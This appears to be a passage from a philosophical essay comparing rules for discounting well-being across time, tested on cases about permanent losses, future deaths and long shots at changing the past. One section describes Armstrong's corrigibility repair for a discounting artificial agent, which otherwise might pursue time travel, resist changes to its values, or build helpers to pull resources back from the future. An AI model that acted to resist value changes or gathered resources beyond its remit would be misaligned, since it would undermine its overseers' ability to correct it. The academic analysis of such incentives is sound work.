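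Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, doubts that rational people must obey the stationarity axiom. Suppose you prefer a three-evening menu of fish, vegetables, fish to one of vegetables, fish, vegetables. By stationarity, you must still prefer the first menu if an extra evening of fish is added to the start of both. Someone who dislikes having fish twice in a row would prefer the second, and that isn't irrational.

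Someone who breaks the axiom may also never change their mind, as we saw with the experiments on money. A person can prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks, but prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, and still be willing to wait for the $50 when the three years are up.

To connect the axiom with keeping to a plan, Callender uses three conditions that the economist Yoram Halevy defined in 2015. Each of them requires your ranking of two outcomes to survive a shift in time:

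| Condition | What moves |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | Both outcomes, while the moment of judging stays put |
| Consistency | The moment of judging, while both outcomes stay put |
| Invariance | The moment of judging and both outcomes together |

Any two of consistency, invariance and stationarity imply the third. For example, suppose your preferences satisfy consistency and invariance, and in 2026 you prefer a hospital programme that pays off in 2030 to one that pays off in 2033. By invariance, you would have the same preference in 2027 between programmes that pay off in 2031 and 2034. By consistency, you must already have that preference in 2026. So delaying both payoffs by a year does not change your ranking, which is stationarity.

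Researchers have to question people at two times to test all three conditions. Callender cites a study in rural Nigeria that did so. About 43% of participants broke consistency, but only around half of that group also broke stationarity. More people broke invariance than either of the other conditions. Those who broke consistency alone were often short of cash, which is a good reason to change a plan.

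Callender then builds what he thinks is the best argument for the exponential curve. Invariance is reasonable because caring about a date in itself is arbitrary, and consistency is reasonable because other people can exploit someone who lacks it. Together they imply stationarity, which, along with some standard axioms about utility, implies an exponential curve.

He eventually rejects this argument, because to exploit you, somebody would have to know when you will change your mind and what you will pay. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* gives the example of a person who discounts at 5% in every period except one, when the rate is 4.99%. In theory this person could be exploited, but hardly anyone will be waiting to take advantage of a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point.

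People also change, and Callender sees no reason why they should always defer to what they used to want. It would be strange to buy a bright orange car only because you wanted one ten years ago. He also doubts that we can separate the passing of time from the ageing and other changes that come with it. He accepts that the exponential standard suits short-term decisions, such as setting an alarm for the next morning, but thinks such cases are rare.

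His objection about changing tastes applies to individuals, and he limits his paper to them. It has less force against a government adding up well-being, because a person's well-being in 2050 already reflects what they will enjoy then. The government can be consistent about how much 2050 matters without assuming that anyone's taste in cars will stay the same.

### How neutrality about time can lead to discounting

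Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, later derived the exponential curve from premises that many opponents of discounting accept. Temporal neutrality is the view that when something happens has no importance in itself. He distinguishes a tensed version, on which it makes no difference whether something is past, present or future, from a tenseless version, on which its date makes no difference.

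Time consistency requires that your ranking of dated outcomes stay the same as the present moves, which it should if the present moment has no special importance. Time invariance requires that the ranking stay the same when the present and the outcomes' dates all shift by the same amount, which it should if no date has special importance. Together, the two conditions imply stationarity, and hence an exponential discount curve.

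Neutrality about time can permit a 5% discount rate because both conditions leave the gap between the two outcomes unchanged. A person who discounts at 5% gives no particular date special weight but always favours the earlier of two dates. They treat 95 units in one year as equal to 100 units in the next, whether the years are 2026 and 2027 or 4526 and 4527.

To rule this out, Callender considers a stricter condition, that the gap not matter either. If you prefer a red car to a blue one, you must prefer the red car even if the blue one would arrive today and the red one in a hundred years. Only a discount rate of zero meets this condition. The milder conditions allow any rate, including a negative one that gives later years more weight.

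The stricter condition seems closer to what the philosophers Callender cites had in mind. He quotes Rawls's view that "something's being earlier or later" is not a rational ground for giving it more or less regard. Someone who agrees with Rawls can't accept a rule that always gives the earlier of two equal benefits more weight.

The derivation also makes exponential discounting harder to defend against the Bruno example. If it makes no difference whether something is past or future, then 1600 must count for more than 1601 by the same proportion as 2026 counts for more than 2027, and the weights rise by 5% a year all the way back to Bruno. A defender who uses delay-based weights and accepts the derivation therefore can't say that the rule applies only to the future. Callender suggests restricting the tensed premise to the future, since many people care less about pain once it is over, but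 a defender who does this must give up the claim that the curve follows from neutrality between past, present and future.

### Comparing endless futures

The second formal argument starts from a problem with infinite sums. If there is no last generation, total well-being is infinite whether every generation has 1 unit or 2. We therefore can't use the undiscounted sum to show that the 2-unit future is better, or that sparing one generation a war would improve the 1-unit future.

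Perhaps some cleverer formula could do this while still treating generations equally. We would want it to meet two demands:

- Equal treatment: if two generations exchange their levels of well-being, the new history is exactly as good as the old one.
- Sensitivity: if a change makes at least one generation better off and none worse off, the new history is better.

The first demand cannot allow every rearrangement of generations if we also accept sensitivity. Suppose every second generation has 1 unit and the others have none, and we take the unit away from one generation. By sensitivity, the history is now worse. But it still has infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so we could have produced it by rearranging the generations. If every rearrangement left a history equally good, the new history would be both worse than the old one and equally good. The usual version of equal treatment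 therefore covers only exchanges among a finite number of generations.

The economist Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that even with this modest version, no continuous ranking of endless histories can satisfy both demands. A ranking is continuous if, whenever one history is strictly better than another, it stays better when every generation's well-being changes by a small enough amount.

In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that dropping continuity doesn't help if we want a formula that gives every history a numerical score. To see why, suppose that each generation's well-being is either 0 or 1 and that some formula meets both demands.

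1. There are infinitely many fractions between 0 and 1, but we can number them first, second, third and so on, and assign one to each generation.
2. For any number r between 0 and 1, let L(r) be the history in which the generations with fractions below r have 1 unit and the rest have 0. Let U(r) be the same history with one of the zeros raised to 1. By sensitivity, U(r) scores higher, so there is a gap between the two scores.
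3. If s is larger than r, then L(s) scores higher than U(r). Infinitely many generations have fractions between r and s, and they all have 1 unit in L(s). If the generation we raised in U(r) isn't one of them, exchange its level with that of one that is, which leaves the score unchanged. Now L(s) is at least as good for every generation and better for some.
4. The gaps for different values of r therefore never overlap. Each gap contains some fraction, and no two gaps contain the same one. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so we have a contradiction.

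A discounted sum avoids the problem by giving up equal treatment. Someone could instead give up numerical scores. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying both demands exist, but later work found that nobody can write down an explicit rule for one, so a hospital could make little use of them.

Kenneth Arrow thought Koopmans had given a "crushing answer" to anyone who refused to discount. As Arrow summarised it, any ranking of endless futures that is continuous and sensitive must show some impatience. Chichilnisky and colleagues doubt Koopmans meant this to apply to generations. He was writing about a single consumer, and he assumed an endless future to avoid dealing with the consumer's age and death. They also report that Diamond himself later argued against using these results to decide whether to discount the welfare of future generations.

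Whatever their original purpose, the theorems apply to any endless sequence, including a sequence of generations. But they support much less than a 5% discount rate. If each generation's well-being has an upper limit, any list of weights with a finite total will give every history a finite score. A rate of a millionth of a percent or Lattimore and Hutter's 1/tᵝ would do. The theorems also don't determine which demand to give up. A person who considers equal treatment more important than having a score for every conceivable history can accept the mathematics and still refuse to discount.

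### If humanity will come to an end

The difficulty may never arise, because humanity won't last for ever. Chichilnisky and colleagues show that we can add up everybody's well-being without any pure time preference if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and there are limits on how good or bad one life can be. The expected total is then finite too, and we can use it to compare policies.

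With a steady population and a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years. If the risk drops to 0.001% after two centuries and stays there, the expectation rises to about 82,000 years, which is still finite. Chichilnisky and colleagues say that the expected population is obviously finite if the population eventually stabilises and some chance of extinction remains, however small. This is correct as long as the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero.

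But the expected future can be infinite even if extinction is certain in the long run. Suppose the chance that humanity lasts at least t more years is 1/(1 + t). This chance shrinks towards zero, so humanity will certainly die out eventually. To find the expected number of years, we add up the chances of reaching each one. The sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. The yearly risk falls to about 1% after a century and 0.1% after a millennium, and it keeps falling. A growing population can cause the same problem even if the risk is constant. If the risk is 0.1% a year and the population grows by 1% a year for as long as humanity survives, the expected number of people is infinite.

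We would also have to be completely certain that humanity won't last for ever, since any chance of endless good lives makes the expected total infinite. If the total were infinite, the two hospital programmes would tie, as they did with an endless past, unless we added up only the differences between them.

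## Other weighting rules, tested on the same cases

Someone who gives up the exponential curve still has to decide how much each year counts. Economists have proposed several other rules, and Armstrong has suggested a repair for artificial agents that discount. We can compare them all on three cases:

- Well-being is 100 units a year. Unless we give something up now, it will fall to 99 in year 1,000 and stay there for ever. How many units is it worth giving up to prevent this?
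- We can prevent either one death now or a million deaths in 500 years.
- We can provide a benefit now for certain, or take a one-in-a-billion chance of providing an equal benefit 500 years ago.

Suppose we discount at 5% a year, dividing by 1.05 for each year into the future, and extend the same curve into the past. Preventing the permanent loss is then worth about 10⁻²⁰ of a unit. One death now outweighs the million later deaths by about 39,000 to 1, and the small chance of affecting the past outweighs the certain benefit by about 39 to 1.

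### Counting only the risk of extinction

The simplest alternative is extinction discounting, which has no pure time preference. If the annual risk of extinction is h, a year t years ahead gets a weight of (1 − h)ᵗ, and past years get full weight. With Stern's figure of 0.1% for h, preventing the permanent loss is worth 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰/0.001, or about 368 units. The million deaths count as about 606,000, and the certain benefit is worth a billion times as much as the long shot.

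The last two verdicts seem right, but 368 units is a large sacrifice to require. We would have to be willing to lose a third of our well-being for eleven years to spare people after the year 3000 a loss of 1%. Nordhaus's wrinkle raised the same worry. The amount also depends heavily on a guess about h. If h is 0.01% a year, preventing the loss is worth about 9,000 units.

Beard and Kaczmarek point out that 0.1% a year is a larger risk than it looks, citing an estimate that it would make people more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash. They also restrict h to the background risk, the part that doesn't depend on the choice we are making. If a policy would make extinction more likely, the lost future counts against it, and we can't use that added risk as a reason to give the future less weight.

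### Hyperbolic weights

The hyperbola 1/(1 + kt) fits people's choices better than an exponential curve. With k at 0.05, it starts almost like a 5% discount rate but falls much more slowly later. A death in 500 years has a weight of 1/26, so the million deaths count as about 38,500.

The permanent loss is a bigger problem for this rule. The weights 1/(1 + kt) shrink too slowly to have a finite total, so a loss of one unit a year forever is infinitely bad whenever it starts. Under this rule, we should give up everything to prevent it, and we can't say that a permanent loss starting in year 1,000 is worse than one starting in year 2,000.

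If we extend the hyperbola backwards, the weight reaches 20 for a benefit 19 years ago and becomes infinite at t = −1/k, which here is 20 years ago. Before that, 1 + kt is negative, so a benefit 500 years ago has a weight of −1/24, and curing a headache in 1526 would count as a harm. The long shot loses only for this absurd reason. We could instead use 1/(1 + k|t|), which falls in both directions. The benefit in 1526 then has a weight of 1/26, and the long shot loses by 26 billion to one. People treat past sums of money roughly this way, but this rule brings back the regret that Caplin and Leahy described, as well as plans that don't last.

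The blog post *Hyperbolic Discounting and Pascal's Mugging* criticises the hyperbola for giving distant rewards too much weight. Its example is Alice, who has to complete five tasks to launch a shoe company and has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, so her overall chance is about 3%. The hyperbola 1/(1 + 6 × 5) gives nearly the same answer, but for ten tasks it gives 1.6% when her real chance is 0.1%. People who judge long plans this way will chase grand, unlikely rewards, and someone promising a distant utopia can exploit them.

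This is a good objection to using a hyperbola for known risks, but it doesn't show how much the well-being of later people matters. The post also mentions a defence of the curve for unknown risks. Suppose the yearly risk is constant, but we are unsure how large it is. If we think smaller risks are likelier, with the probability of each possible risk h proportional to e^(−h/k), then our average chance of lasting t years is exactly 1/(1 + kt).

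### Averaging over uncertain rates

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, applied similar reasoning to interest rates. Nobody knows what investments will earn over the coming centuries. He argued that we should average the weights that the possible rates imply, not the rates themselves. If rate r₁ has probability p₁, rate r₂ has probability p₂ and so on, the weight t years ahead is

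A(t) = p₁e^(−r₁t) + p₂e^(−r₂t) + …

Suppose rates of 1% and 7% are equally likely, and a benefit is 200 years away. Its weight is 0.135 at 1% and 0.0000008 at 7%. The average weight is 0.0677, equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.35%. A constant rate of 4%, the average of the two rates, would give a weight about 200 times smaller. The 7% case adds almost nothing to the average weight, which therefore depends almost entirely on the 1% case. As the delay grows, the effective rate approaches the lowest rate we think possible.

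If we extend the formula backwards, the highest rate dominates instead. A benefit 200 years ago has a weight of 7.4 at 1% and about 1.2 million at 7%. The average is about 601,000, which corresponds to a constant rate of 6.65%.

| Distance in time | Effective rate for the future | Effective rate for the past |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.56% | 4.44% |
| 50 years | 2.29% | 5.71% |
| 200 years | 1.35% | 6.65% |
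| 500 years | 1.14% | 6.86% |

Averaging therefore helps a lot with the future deaths. If the rate were known to be 4%, the million deaths would count as about 0.002 of a present death, but with averaging they count as about 3,370. Averaging helps less with the permanent loss, which then counts as 0.0023 of a unit, or about 20 hours at one unit a year. It makes the result for the past much worse. The long shot would narrowly lose if the rate were known to be 4%, but with averaging it wins by about 793,000 to 1.

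Weitzman could reply that he was writing about returns on capital. We have records of what investments earned in past centuries, so we have no reason to average over guesses. But the method causes trouble when we apply it to uncertainty about pure time preference, which Weitzman considered in another paper on climate damage. A philosopher might be 99% sure that well-being shouldn't be discounted at all, but give a 1% chance to the view that it should be discounted at 5%, in the past as well as the future. If she averages the weights, she should prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of a benefit 600 years ago to the same benefit for certain now, by about 50 to 1.

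She can avoid this by giving a weight of 1 on both views to a date other than the present. If she uses the date 600 years ago, the present has an average weight of about 0.99 and the long shot loses badly. But the method doesn't determine which date to use.

Economists know a version of this problem as the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. Suppose we can spend £1 now to produce a benefit in 200 years. If we average the benefit's present values at 1% and 7%, the project is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds £14.78. If we instead average what the £1 would grow to at each rate, the benefit must exceed about £601,000. Freeman (2010) proved that in the economy Weitzman described, the second method can lead us to reject projects that would increase expected utility, because it ignores people's preference for spreading consumption evenly over time. He concluded that Weitzman was right. But his argument is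 about investments with uncertain returns, so it doesn't help the philosopher choose a date.

Even for investments, Weitzman's result depends on low interest rates persisting. If rates tend to drift back towards an average, he says the result can still hold for the coming centuries but fail over millennia, which would affect the weight given to the permanent loss.

Millner reaches a similar conclusion about pure time preference with a different argument. He imagines planners who disagree about the discount rate but don't want to impose their opinions on others, so each judges next year's well-being partly by the other's standards. Suppose one planner has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.95, and each gives the other's view a tenth of the weight. Each planner's view then includes part of the other's, which includes part of the first's, and so on. Their views mix more the further ahead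 they look, until both discount the distant future at about 2.8% a year. If each gives the other's view only a hundredth of the weight, they agree on about 1.8%, and as this weight approaches zero, the rate approaches the more patient planner's 1%. This may be a sensible way for officials to settle a disagreement, but if both are too impatient, they will still agree on a rate that is too high.

### Adding a term for the long run

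Chichilnisky's own proposal is to keep the discounted sum and add something to it. In Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, the total has the form

W = (w₀ + d·w₁ + d²·w₂ + …) + c × (long-run level)

where the long-run level is the amount of well-being per year that history eventually settles at, and c is a positive number we have to choose. She wanted to rule out dictatorship of the present and also dictatorship of the future, in which no change to any finite number of generations can reverse a strict preference. She proves that every rule of a certain regular kind that avoids both has this form, although the weights in the first part don't have to be exponential.

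The permanent loss lowers the long-run level by 1, so preventing it is worth c units. If c is 20, we should give up as many as 20 units to prevent it, even if it starts in a million years. But the million deaths don't change the long-run level if humanity recovers from them, so they affect only the discounted sum, where one death now still outweighs them by 39,000 to 1 at 5%. A famine that lasted from year 1,000 to year 1,000,000 and then ended would also have almost no weight. The rule doesn't help with the past, because the long-run level is the same whichever benefit we choose. If we extend the discounted part backwards, the rule still ranks the long shot higher.

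The rule can also leave us without a best plan. Suppose a forest will recover whenever we stop overusing it, and each extra year of overuse slightly raises the discounted sum. Waiting another year to stop is then always better, because the delay doesn't affect the long-run level. But if we never stop, we lose the forest and the long-run term with it. In Chichilnisky's model of a renewable resource, a best plan exists only if the discount rate falls to zero over time.

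She suggests that our perception of time may have this feature. We notice a change in a loud sound less than an equal change in a quiet one, and perhaps a year's delay matters less to us the further off an event already is. This would give year t a weight of tᴷ, with K negative. She says that such weights always have a finite total, but this is true only if K is below −1. K = −1 has the same problem as the hyperbola. If K is −2, the total is finite and a million deaths in year 500 count as much as four deaths in year 1, so this version would narrowly get the second case right.

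Chichilnisky accepts that life on earth will end. The long-run level is then zero whatever we do, so the extra term can't favour any policy. She answers that the rule still gives good advice about a long but finite history. In her model, if we give every year up to some final date equal weight, then the later that date is, the larger the share of its time the best plan spends close to the highest level of well-being that could last for ever. Her own rule leads to the same level. The rule is therefore a reasonable guide for managing a forest, but it doesn't help with temporary disasters.

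### Weighting the worse off instead of the earlier

Zuber and Asheim (2010), in *Justifying Social Discounting*, keep the shrinking weights but assign them by well-being instead of date. The worst-off generation gets a weight of 1, the next worst-off gets β, the next β², and so on, where β is a number below 1:

W = w₍₁₎ + β·w₍₂₎ + β²·w₍₃₎ + …

Here w₍₁₎ is the lowest level of well-being, w₍₂₎ the second lowest, and so on. Suppose three generations have 10, 20 and 30 units of well-being and β is 0.5. The total is 27.5, whatever order the generations come in. An ordinary discounted sum gives 27.5 if well-being rises over time and 42.5 if it falls.

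This rule treats generations equally regardless of their dates. But if each generation is better off than the one before, ranking generations by well-being puts them in date order, and the rule gives the same weights as exponential discounting. So its results in our cases depend on whether well-being grows. To compare this rule with the others, we treat each year as a generation and set β to 1/1.05.

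If well-being is otherwise the same every year, the million deaths make year 500 the worst-off year, and they count as a million. If well-being rises so steadily that people in year 500 are still better off than everyone before them, the million deaths count as only 0.000025 of a death now. Zuber and Asheim make the same distinction for climate change. If later generations will be richer despite the damage, a society more averse to inequality should discount them more and cut emissions gradually, as Nordhaus recommends. If climate change will make them poorer than us, the discount rate should be negative and we should act strongly.

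The permanent loss requires an extra step, because if infinitely many generations have 99 units and a thousand have 100, a list from worst off to best off would never reach the people with 100. Zuber and Asheim therefore start with the lowest level that well-being keeps returning to in the long run, and subtract a weighted total of how far any worse-off generations fall below it. On their scale, the permanent loss lowers the value of history from 100 to 99. A sacrifice of s units this year would lower it by s/21, so preventing the loss is worth sacrificing up to 21 units. This seems much more reasonable than 368 units or 10⁻²⁰. But if the loss occurs, the thousand better years before it add nothing to the value of history, and neither would making them better still. Zuber and Asheim accept this insensitivity to avoid the impossibility theorems.

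Zuber and Asheim consider only generations from the present onwards. If we include earlier ones, the problem with the past returns in a growing economy. Suppose every year since 1526 has been better than the one before. Then 1526 ranks 500 places below 2026, and a benefit in 1526 has 39 billion times the weight of an equal benefit now, so the long shot again wins by 39 to 1. A defender of the rule can at least say that people in 1526 get this weight because they were badly off, and that equally badly-off people in 2526 would get the same weight. But it is hard to believe that being slightly worse off than 500 other generations makes someone's headache billions of times more important.

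Under this rule, the ranking of two options can also depend on the well-being of people the choice doesn't affect. Zuber and Asheim compare two histories in which the first two generations have either 1 and 4 units or 2 and 2, and everyone later has 5. If β is above 0.5, the first history is better. If everyone later has 2 instead of 5, the second is better, although the later people are equally well off in both histories. They think this is defensible, because the 4 units go to the second worst-off generation in the first comparison and to the best-off one in the second. But to choose between two programmes, a hospital using the rule would need to predict how well off people will be for centuries.

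### A ceiling on the total

We might keep the discounted sum and put a limit on how much it can matter. One way is to let S be the discounted sum, including the past, and to value history at

V = B × (1 − e^(−S/B))

which rises with S but never goes above the ceiling B. Because V always rises with S, it ranks certain outcomes in the same order as the discounted sum. The ceiling therefore makes no difference to the permanent loss or the million deaths.

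It can change our choice about the past, because that choice involves a gamble. If B is a hundred million times as large as the benefit on offer, even an enormous addition to S is worth at most a hundred million such benefits. A one-in-a-billion chance of that addition is then worth at most a tenth of the benefit, so the certain benefit is worth at least ten times as much as the gamble. If B is ten billion times as large as the benefit, the gamble is still worth about ten times as much as the certain benefit.

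A ceiling that low has strange consequences for ordinary choices. Suppose B is worth a hundred million headaches. Curing one headache for everyone alive would be barely better than curing one for a billion people, and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity would matter less than curing a single headache. This is the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas warned about. If we raise the ceiling enough to avoid these results, it no longer protects us from long shots at changing the past.

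### Armstrong's repair

Armstrong wanted to stop a discounting agent from putting its effort into time travel. He doesn't think we should discount at all, and would rather account directly for facts such as the likelihood that later people will be richer. But some designs for artificial agents may need discounting for practical reasons, so he suggests making them safer through corrigibility, which here means that people can change an agent's values without giving it a reason to resist.

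1. The agent starts with weights that fall by 10% a year from its first day.
2. At some point the designers replace its weights on everything before the present. They can set them all to zero, or make them fall towards the past in the same way as they fall towards the future. Armstrong says that as a mathematician his first instinct was the symmetrical version, which makes the present the most important time ever.
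3. By its old standards, the agent loses something from this change, because its later self won't search for a way back to the first day. The designers therefore credit it with exactly that much utility. If it expected 100 units from its old plan and 97 after the change, it gets 3. It now has no reason to prevent the change or to bring it about.
4. The designers repeat this regularly, perhaps continuously, so that no past date ever becomes much more valuable than the present.

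If the weights are reset every month, an earlier moment is worth at most about 1.008 times as much as the present, so a 0.1% chance of reaching one is never worth pursuing.

Armstrong admits that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent could still build helpers to bring resources back from the future. At a discount rate of 10%, a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting resources back from 100 years ahead is worth about fourteen times as much as leaving them there. Resetting the agent's view of the past doesn't prevent this, because the helpers come from its future.

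He also suggests limiting how much utility any one moment can contain. If the present is already close to its limit, a shipment from the future can't improve it much. The limit could be higher for later dates, to give the agent more freedom as time goes on. But a limit low enough to discourage the helpers would also leave the agent with little reason to improve the present by ordinary means.

With this repair, the agent prefers a certain benefit now to a small chance of affecting the past. The other two verdicts stay the same because the agent still discounts the future exponentially. The repair also doesn't settle how much Bruno's death matters, because we can't work that out by changing our weights whenever they become inconvenient.

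### What governments do

Official rules now borrow from several of these ideas. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, publishes a manual called the Green Book for judging public projects. It starts with a discount rate of 3.5%, which falls for later years. An independent review that the Treasury commissioned, by Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommends lower rates throughout:

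| Years from now | Existing rate | Recommended rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 31 to 75 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| After 125 | No calculation | Explicit analysis of welfare |

Each rate applies only to the years in its row. Under the existing rates, £100 in 125 years is worth £2.74 today. It would be worth £4.46 under the recommended rates and £1.36 under a constant 3.5%. Freeman and Groom say that Britain introduced falling rates in 2003 and many governments followed.

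These are rates for money, and only a small part of them is pure time preference. The existing 3.5% is the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom would keep the 0.5%, which by itself would make the million deaths in 500 years count as about 83,000. They lower the rate in later years mostly because growth is uncertain and could stay low for a long time. This is close to Weitzman's reasoning, though they fitted their model to British consumption data going back to 1830.

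They also recommend a lower rate, starting at 1.5%, for projects that would help most in a disaster, such as preparations for a pandemic. For very long projects such as cleaning up nuclear sites, they think there may be no suitable standard list of rates, because small errors in the rate compound over time. They say officials should instead work out the effects on welfare directly, and publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period so that people can discuss whether they are fair. This seems wise, but it doesn't settle our first two cases, because officials who analyse welfare in year 500 still have to decide whether a death then matters as much as a death now.

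Falling rates can also lead a department to reverse its plans. Suppose it can have £100 million in 2066 or £103.2 million in 2067. In 2026, the rate between those years in the existing table is 3.0%, so the later sum is worth more. If the department applies the same table again in 2046, the rate is 3.5%, so the earlier sum is worth more.

In 2026, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* still applied a 3.5% discount rate to short-term proposals. According to the American radio station WDEZ, the Treasury has since said it will cut the rate to 3%. It plans to publish the details, including its response to the review, with the budget on 28 October 2026.

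### The verdicts side by side

Every rule with a discount rate uses 5% here, except Weitzman's, which uses 1% and 7%. The table extends each rule to the past even where its author did not.

| Rule | Worth giving up to prevent the permanent loss | A million deaths in 500 years count as | Long shot at the past | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting | 10⁻²⁰ units | 0.000025 deaths | Wins by 39 to 1 | Fails all three cases |
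| Extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 368 units | 606,000 deaths | Loses | Can require very large sacrifices |
| Hyperbola, k = 0.05 | No limit | 38,500 deaths | Loses, because the weight is negative | Infinite weight 20 years ago; plans don't last |
| Weitzman's averaging | 0.0023 units | 3,370 deaths | Wins by 793,000 to 1 | The highest rate governs the past |
| Chichilnisky's mixture | c units | 0.000025 deaths | Wins by 39 to 1 | Neglects disasters that end; may have no best plan |
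| Rank, if well-being is otherwise level | 21 units | 1 million deaths | Loses | Good years above the long-run level add nothing |
| Rank, if well-being always rises | 10⁻²⁰ units | 0.000025 deaths | Wins by 39 to 1 | Same weights as exponential discounting |
| Ceiling on the discounted sum | 10⁻²⁰ units | 0.000025 deaths | Loses only if the ceiling is low | Large benefits stop mattering |
| Armstrong's repair | 10⁻²⁰ units | 0.000025 deaths | Loses | Helpers from the future; neglects later people |
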